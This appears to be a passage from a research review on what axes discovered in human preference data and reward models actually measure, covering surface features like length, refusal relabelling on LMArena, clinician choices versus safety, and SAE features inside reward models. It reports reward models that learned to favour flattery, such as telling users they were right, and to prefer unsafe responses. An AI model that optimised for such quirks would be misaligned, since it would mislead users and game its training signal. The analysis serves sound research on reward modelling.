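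Even the second developer shouldn't reverse the weight everywhere, because a feature named "refuses user's request" also covers refusals of harmless questions, which people can reasonably object to. PRISM participants also marked down refusal language.

Clarifying questions in HH-RLHF show how much depends on the exact name. Movva and colleagues report a consistent dislike of uncertainty and clarifying questions, and they warn that a reward model could learn to avoid any uncertainty. Their full list of features is more mixed:

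| Feature in HH-RLHF | Win-rate effect |
|---|---|
| Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| Gives specific details, including targeted clarifying questions | +6 |
| Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 |
| Asks the user "why" | +4 |
| Asks for clarification instead of giving advice | +3 |
| Asks for clarification when the question is unclear | 0 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |

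*Percentage points. Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.*

Annotators seem to dislike evasive responses and generic questions much more than questions in general. An axis that combined all of these would penalise a chatbot for asking which medicine someone had taken. The analyst should estimate the effect separately for clear and ambiguous prompts.

### Relabelling as a test by intervention

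The win-rate effects are correlations, but an analyst can change the labels and see what a reward model learns. Movva and colleagues did this for refusal by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, then training a reward model on the altered data.

Without the swaps, the model scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. It had learned to prefer unsafe responses. With 1,000 pairs swapped, it scored 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

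In the experiment, labels on a small, identifiable group of pairs strongly affected the reward model's behaviour. Weakening the voters' preference alone would have moved accuracy towards 25%, so the model must have learned something new from the swapped labels. Swapping the labels on 1,000 random pairs would be a useful control. The analyst should also test harmless requests, because a reward model that scores every refusal highly could do well on unsafe requests.

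The same swaps changed LMArena's chatbot ranking. When the team recalculated the Elo scores, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Anyone who publishes such a ranking has in effect decided how to treat refusals, even if they didn't think about it.

The method also works for other features, such as formatting. The analyst could swap or remove the pairs that score highest on a formatting axis, retrain, and measure accuracy on a benchmark where formatting is balanced. If accuracy rises, the original labels were training the model on something unhelpful, but if it falls, formatting may have provided useful information.

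### When experts choose responses that are no safer

Using expert annotators doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The clinicians also scored responses from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, got a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

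Across the 12 models in the published table, the correlation between preference score and failure rate is only about −0.06. (A plot of the same quantities in the paper gives −0.61, which doesn't match the table.) But the models didn't all answer the same cases, and some got more of the difficult ones that involved images. Comparing the two responses in a pair avoids this problem:

| Criterion | Chosen response scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen response scored lower |
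|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

*Calculated from the published rates for about 5,160 pairs.*

When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the response they had scored as safer 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy was 97%. These results are much more favourable to preference than the paper's title suggests, though some of the agreement may be a halo effect, because the same clinician scored the responses and chose between them. Preference is a weak safety signal mainly when the harmlessness scores tie, because the choice then depends on something other than harmlessness.

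Elhassan and colleagues suggest that this was often surface appeal. They predicted the choices from two sets of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing and approaches 1 for perfect prediction. Harmlessness and accuracy scores gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. But the second set isn't purely about form, because clinicians judged clarity and completeness, and a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

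The surface features and safety scores also overlap heavily. Combined, they gave 0.731, with a negligible contribution from refusals and advice to seek urgent care. Surface features added about 0.18 to what the safety scores explained, and safety scores added about 0.14 to what the surface features explained.

An axis learned from such choices could correlate well with safety ratings while getting much of its accuracy from clarity or length. To check, the analyst should test it on pairs with equal safety scores, then on pairs that differ in safety but have similar length and clarity.

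### Four questions about a feature

**Is the feature relevant to the prompt?** People or a model can mark the prompts where the feature matters, without seeing the annotators' choices. The analyst then estimates the feature's effect separately on marked and unmarked prompts. If the penalty for mentioning sustainability disappears when users ask about low-carbon travel, the overall effect came from irrelevant mentions. If it remains, at least some annotators probably dislike the subject or the way the responses handled it. Relevance can be a matter of degree. In PRISM, the weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics.

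**Is it stable within a person?** A taste should persist from one conversation to the next. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in the weight they gave length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. But when they estimated weights separately from two halves of each person's conversations, the correlation between the halves averaged 0.02 across the twelve features. That doesn't disprove stable tastes, because most people had only about six conversations. Even in simulations where people had stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was 0.044.

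The earlier formula for averaging three annotators' ratings also applies to averaging over conversations. With a correlation of 0.044 between halves of about three conversations each, a reliability of 0.5 would take roughly 60 conversations per person. For shorter histories, the analyst should estimate how much tastes vary across everyone instead of trusting individual profiles. In PRISM, personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model shared by all participants improved it by 1.11 points. A consistent preference for a feature isn't necessarily legitimate, since someone can mistake length for accuracy every time.

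**Do people endorse the feature when someone points it out?** Researchers can test this by naming the feature directly, for example by telling someone that they usually choose lists and asking whether they want more of them. Asking people for their reasons won't answer the question, because the reasons PRISM participants gave closely followed the attributes they perceived and had almost no link with measured length.

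Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this with moral dilemmas and films. After each choice, participants saw what the model had inferred about their preferences and could correct it. When they could only accept or remove an inference, their corrections raised the model's accuracy in predicting their other choices by 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no detectable difference for films. The film participants still preferred the corrected profiles. Endorsement therefore shows what people want counted, which may differ from what predicts their next choice. These experiments didn't include judgments of chatbot responses, so the method still needs to be tested on them.

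**Do people still want the feature when a model maximises it?** People may like a little more detail but dislike the responses a chatbot gives after training that rewards detail without limit. In the rubric training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, for example, responses became much longer and less concise. A simple test is to generate many responses to each prompt, select the one that scores highest on the axis, and ask people to compare it with an ordinary response. The analyst can increase the number of candidates until people stop preferring the selected response.

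*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends running such tests with at least two different chatbots and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. The same precaution applies when removing a feature, since the length penalty made a chatbot overconfident. None of the 30 published debiasing works the paper surveys reports enough evidence to show that a fix removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

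The answers suggest different treatments for the four features:

| Feature | Main evidence | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | Annotators differ widely | Give each person their own weight |
| Sustainability | Often irrelevant to the prompt | Collect pairs where it matters, then re-estimate |
| Refusals on LMArena | Voters reward unsafe responses | Relabel the harmful pairs and test harmless requests separately |
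| Clarifying questions | Effect depends on the kind of question | Split the axis and separate clear from ambiguous prompts |

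## How often discovered axes are surface features

None of the studies discussed here reports what share of discovered axes are surface features. As the nearest substitute, this report sorted the published features that Movva and colleagues describe. By this count, 18% concern length or layout, and the share rises to 42% if tone, hedging and other matters of manner are included. Among features with large effects on people's choices, the figures are 31% and 46%. These percentages come from one method and seven datasets, and they change a good deal with the choice of denominator.

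### The coding rule

Movva and colleagues trained a separate 32-feature network on each dataset, which makes 224 features. They list the 160 whose descriptions passed the fidelity test, with each one's win-rate effect and how often it is active. They also report that 98 of the 160 significantly predict choices. The count puts each description into one of five categories:

| Category | What belongs in it | Example |
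|---|---|---|
| Length or layout | How much text there is and how it is arranged | "gives terse responses" |
| Manner | Tone, hedging, pleasantries, commentary around the answer, mentions of being an AI | "uses informal or slang language" |
| Refusal or compliance | Whether the response does what the user asked | "refuses user's request" |
| Topic | Which subjects the response covers or leaves out | "doesn't discuss food or cooking" |
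| Value or substantive quality | What the response recommends, and how relevant or specific it is | "gives concrete, actionable advice" |

A description that mixes several properties goes in the category that most of its wording describes. Clarifying questions count as substance, because a user who gets a question instead of an answer gets different content. A generic closing question such as "Anything else?" counts as manner.

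The strict count includes only length and layout, and the broad count adds manner. Neither count depends on where the line between topic and value is drawn, so the table combines those two categories.

| Dataset | Described | Length or layout | Manner | Refusal or compliance | Topic, value or quality | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 27% | 50% |
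| Community Alignment | 31 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 26 | 6% | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 8% | 38% |
| PRISM | 23 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9% | 52% |
| Reddit | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 31% | 63% |
| Tulu | 19 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 37% | 53% |
| **All** | **160** | **29** | **38** | **15** | **78** | **18%** | **42%** |

These are the 29 features in the strict count, in shortened form:

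| Dataset | Length or layout features |
|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold; no lists or options; terse; structured and detailed; brief without explanation; detailed instead of minimal |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists; prose without an outline or letter template |
| HH-RLHF | Verbose; terse |
| PRISM | No lists or steps; only "yes" |
| Reddit | Concise advice; long explanation or anecdote; terse; several sentences with explanations; brief and without substance |
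| PKU-SafeRLHF | Essay-style instead of concise; prose instead of numbered lists (two features); minimal; brief and without detail |
| Tulu | Structured, with lists or steps; JSON code block; one-word yes or no; terse; no Markdown; a single label; short and minimal |

### Borderline cases

Five of the 29 could reasonably be classified differently. LMArena's "structured, detailed content with examples and tools" is partly about substance, and so is the LMArena feature that contrasts detailed explanations and ethical reasoning with minimal replies. The other three are Reddit's concise advice, PKU-SafeRLHF's reflective essays and Tulu's structured instructions.

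Ten features outside the strict count could come in:

- **LMArena:** one-sentence refusals, and ignoring an instruction to answer in one word.
- **HH-RLHF:** substantive advice as opposed to a brief, enthusiastic affirmation.
- **PRISM:** an informative answer of several sentences as opposed to a refusal or brief acknowledgment.
- **Reddit:** recommendations with lists and details, one-line jokes, minimal advice, and curt quips.
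- **Tulu:** extra content in place of a one-word label, and commentary or code formatting in place of the requested content.

Moving all five out gives a strict count of 24, or 15%. Moving all ten in instead gives 39, or 24%.

The broad count of 67 is less certain. It would rise to 77, or 48%, if the ten features that are mainly about asking the user something were treated as manner. Nine of the manner features concern hedging or certainty, which can be a matter of accuracy as well as style, and treating them as substance would lower the count to 58, or 36%. Most people would probably call some of the other manner features surface features, such as avoiding the phrase "As an AI". The list was also coded only once, so there is no measure of how often two coders would agree.

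A larger problem is that the count is based on the axes' names, which can be wrong. On Reddit, with word count held fixed, giving concise, direct advice raised a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 points, and giving a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote raised it by 29. If the two features measured only length, in opposite directions, they should not both help, so at least one probably tracks something else, perhaps relevance. An axis with a substantive name could likewise track word count. Correlating each feature's activations with word count and formatting would resolve much of this uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues have released the code needed to produce the activations.

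### Features with large effects

Of the 160 features, 54 change the predicted chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points in either direction.

| Dataset | Features with an effect of 10 points or more | Length or layout | Length, layout or manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Community Alignment | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| HH-RLHF | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| PRISM | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Reddit | 5 | 4 | 4 |
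| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Tulu | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| **All** | **54** | **17 (31%)** | **25 (46%)** |

Length and layout features make up 31% of the features with large effects but only 11% of the other 106. The difference is in the same direction in five of the seven datasets, the exceptions being LMArena and HH-RLHF. Manner features are less common among the features with large effects (15%) than among the rest (28%).

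The 10-point cutoff is not a significance test. A rare feature's estimated effect can exceed it by chance, and a common feature's effect can fall below it yet be well established.

The share would probably be higher without the control for word count. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Movva and colleagues report that features resembling length emerge among the expressed preferences when they leave the control out. An analyst who ranks axes only by how well they predict choices should therefore expect more length axes near the top than this table shows.

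### What to divide by

Dividing by 160 leaves out the 64 features whose descriptions failed. The strict rate over all 224 features would be 13% if none of those 64 concerned length or layout, and 42% if all of them did. For the broad count, the bounds are 30% and 58%.

The true figure is probably nearer the lower bounds, because terseness and bullet points are easy to describe and easy for a judge to recognise. But the describing model was not allowed to use comparatives such as "longer than the other response", so a feature that tracked the relative length of two fairly long responses might have failed because the model could not name it.

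Counting each feature once also gives rare and common features equal weight. On LMArena, the formatting feature is active in 45% of pairs and the one-word-answer feature in 1%. Weighting the features by how often they are active raises the strict rate from 18% to 22% overall, and from 27% to 40% on LMArena. The broad rate rises from 42% to 46%. According to the published activity rates, each pair has four active features on average, and about three of them have a description that passed. In PKU-SafeRLHF, only a little over two do.

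For PCA, the corresponding weight is the variance along each axis, and using it can change the answer greatly. Suppose an analyst keeps 100 axes, and the only one that tracks a surface feature, length, accounts for 30% of the variance they cover. The share of axes that are surface features is then 1% by count and 30% when weighted by variance. The count is useful to someone choosing an axis to name, and the weighted share to someone asking what mostly distinguishes the responses.

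Measuring how much a reward depends on form requires yet another denominator, the part of people's choices that a reward model can predict. The 32 features achieve 93% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement in AUC over chance on LMArena, 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF. So most of what the reward model has learned on HH-RLHF lies outside the features, and counting them reveals little about it.

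### The data and the method change the rate

The broad rate is 16% for Community Alignment and 52% for PRISM. PRISM's mix of 21 models probably explains much of this gap, as well as its refusal features, because models differ in how readily they hedge, offer opinions or mention being an AI. The strict rates are close, at 6% and 9%, so the mix seems to have added differences in manner but not in length.

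The choice of prompts also affects how often axes are surface features. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. If so, running the method on maths problems would tend to produce axes for layout and notation even when people chose by correctness, because the embeddings would contain little else that distinguishes the responses.

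The share of surface features may also depend on how many features the network has. On Community Alignment, a network with 32 features gave 24 that were both well described and distinct from one another, and a network with 128 gave 72. The share could be quite different among the extra 48. Responses may differ in length in only a few ways, in which case most of the additions would be topics, or the larger network may split one formatting feature into separate ones for bold, headings and numbered lists.

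The ICLR version also compares the SAE with two simpler methods, using the same describing and testing procedure for all three:

| Method | Average fidelity | Described, out of 32 | Described and distinct, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding coordinates with the highest variance | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

*Averages over the seven datasets.*

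The later version's average of 19.6 is lower than the 22.9 in the October 2025 version, which supplied the 160 features for the count. A recount from the later version would start from about 137 features.

The middle row is the closest thing so far to the missing test on random directions. Raw embedding coordinates are not discovered preferences, yet about 13 in 32 got a description that passed. The SAE's advantage over arbitrary axes is therefore real but much smaller than its advantage over PCA. PCA has only about five describable axes per dataset, too few to calculate a useful surface-feature rate.

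Refitting may change the count as well. Movva and colleagues trained two networks on HH-RLHF with different seeds and report that a feature from one generally had a very similar counterpart in the other. They matched features by the similarity of their descriptions, which is a weaker test than comparing directions, and they print only five pairs. When they repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, one matched pair joined a feature about withholding instructions for something harmful or rude to a feature about responding briefly without specific details. Under the coding rule, the first would count as refusal and the second as length. The count would therefore change, even though the two features may well activate on the same responses, since refusals are often short.

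### Academic and legal advice

Wedgwood and colleagues come closest to reporting how often discovered axes are surface features. They trained SAEs on responses from two Reddit forums, one on academic life and one on legal problems. They report that many of the features from the academic forum were proxies for how wordy and formal a response was, but they do not say how many. The legal features they highlight are mostly about content, such as whether a response suggests calling the police, filing a lawsuit or installing surveillance equipment. Both forums are on the same website and the method was the same, so even a fairly narrow change of subject can affect what the axes measure.

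They also conclude that people on the academic forum preferred concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal ones. This conclusion needs more caution, because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs across the two forums, compared with roughly 70% on the general dataset and the 50% expected by chance. A strong disagreement about length could produce such a low figure, but so could reversed labels. People on the legal forum also seemed to favour automated comments pointing to outside resources, which is a little odd. If the labels were reversed, the conclusion about people's taste would be too, but the finding about wordy and formal axes would stand because the SAE never used the labels.

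### Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

Several teams have applied SAEs to the internal states of reward models. The features they published can't be used to estimate how common surface features are, because each team chose which features to show.

In an early example, the blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith and Brinkmann (2024) studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained SAEs with 32,000 features on each of six layers, estimated every feature's effect on the reward, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their effects directly. The features they describe look very superficial. The model penalised web addresses so heavily that a response with a made-up link scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its reward,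 as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

Two selection steps favoured surface features. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, out of about 155,000, and the post presents the features that seemed interesting enough to build prompts around. Many others looked helpful, according to the post, including ones for staying on topic and correct grammar. When a commenter called the published features superficial, the reply was that this old model was probably "just very dumb".

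Another commenter's count suggests why the model penalised links. In the HH-RLHF training data, "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen one in 199, so a rule against links would favour the chosen response in 83% of the pairs where it applied. For "I don't know", which the model also penalised, the figure is 58%. The model had learned real regularities in people's choices, but people had probably rejected those responses for other reasons, such as broken links.

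*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* gives the opposite impression. It presents ten of its tens of thousands of features as representative case studies, with names such as "Ethical considerations", "Guidance and support" and "Harmful actions and advice". GPT-4o named the features from text that activated them, and the names were not tested on new text.

Some of the examples suggest simpler names for their features. One of the three for "Ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Two of the three for "Guidance and support" are also friendly sign-offs. Under "Calculations and programming", two of the three end by giving the answer in a LaTeX box, and the third is a sentence about reusable code that also appears under "General advice". Three examples per feature are too few to establish that these are axes for closing phrases and boxed answers,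 but they show that a list of substantive names can hide surface features. The paper also lists as a limitation that its features aren't guaranteed to match human concepts.

Its two experiments tell us more about the model than about whether the features are named correctly. Replacing the trained SAE with random weights lowered the score on RewardBench 2 from 73.6 to 68.4, so most of the performance didn't depend on the learned features. The team also multiplied the weight of one safety feature in the reward. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, changing a weight changes the score wherever that feature is active, so the result is evidence that the feature is active mainly on safe responses. But a feature that detected a stock phrase used in refusals would produce the same result.

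Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, start from existing SAEs and use preference labels to pick 256 directions, those whose features are active much more often in chosen or in rejected responses. A small network then predicts preferences from the scores along these directions. Random directions did nearly as well:

| Input to the reward | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
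| Activations of the SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |

*Accuracy at picking the preferred response.*

As evidence that the directions are meaningful, Liu and colleagues looked up the top ten features for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They print the four they consider directly related to judging whether a statement is correct. One is about untrue remarks, and the others are about concluding statements, negation and joking. Any of those three could reflect wording instead. For instance, true answers to TruthfulQA questions often have to deny something, so a negation feature could predict the right answer even if it doesn't track truth.

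Two more studies each search for a particular kind of feature. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses preference data about safety to look for safety-relevant features in reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features behind the contradictory judgments that arise when someone paraphrases a response or inserts a pattern without changing its meaning. The first search will mostly turn up safety features and the second, because it targets sensitivity to wording, mostly surface features, so neither result shows how common such features are among all the axes.

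### When the most prominent feature was the wrong one

Around 2023, several researchers tried to find a direction in a language model's internal states that separated true statements from false ones, without telling the algorithm which were true. They gave the model each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the methods then ran PCA on the differences between the two internal states and used the first axis as a truth detector. Luo and colleagues later applied nearly the same procedure to preference pairs.

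Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested what such methods find when the text contains a distraction. They used prompts that classified film reviews as "positive" or "negative", and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. The methods classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words, and PCA separated the prompts by the added word instead. Plots of the first three axes still showed a less prominent grouping by sentiment.

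Both versions of a prompt end in the same word, so if the word simply added a fixed amount to the internal state, subtracting one version from the other would remove its effect. Since the effect remained, the model must have represented the combination of answer and extra word in a way that subtraction did not cancel. The same could happen with preference pairs. Subtraction removes only what the two embeddings share exactly, so something common to both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, can still affect the axes.

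In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave her opinion about each review, and the methods learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues also studied a method designed to be more selective than PCA, called contrast-consistent search. It looks for a function p, with values between 0 and 1, that treats the two answers to a question as opposites. For the two versions x⁺ and x⁻, it minimises

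$$\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Any yes/no property h of the question can make both terms zero. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, whether h stands for truth or for "Banana". In practice, this method and PCA made similar predictions, which suggests that the extra condition did little.

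The parallel is only partial, because the researchers inserted their distractions deliberately, and without them the first axis did find the sentiment of the reviews. Reward methods also keep dozens of axes, so a prominent surface feature takes up one or a few of them and need not displace other features. The experiments are most relevant to anyone who interprets only the first axis, or who assumes that a condition such as sparsity will favor meaning over surface features.

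### Which checks each study ran

No study in the table below ran all five checks. The two that controlled for length did so when predicting choices, and neither reports how well length explains an axis's scores. None of the reward-model studies tested its axes on held-out ratings while controlling for length, the comparison that would most directly show how many axes are surface features.

| Study | Held-out attributes | Length control | Random baseline | Correction for many tests | Intervention |
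|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Partly: labelled categories, but the same pairs picked and scored the best head | No | Yes, for mixtures of heads | No | No |
| Movva and colleagues | No, but compared features with annotators' explanations | Yes, when predicting choices | Partly: raw embedding coordinates | Yes | Yes: swapped labels on refusals |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | No | Yes, when predicting choices | No | Yes | No |
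| *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* | No | No | Yes, for accuracy | No | Yes: changed one feature's weight |
| Liu and colleagues, *SparseRM* | No | No | Yes, for accuracy | No | No |
| Smith and Brinkmann | No | No | No | No | Yes: removed features and edited responses |
| Farquhar and colleagues (knowledge, not reward) | Yes: reference answers | No | Yes | No | Yes: inserted words and opinions |
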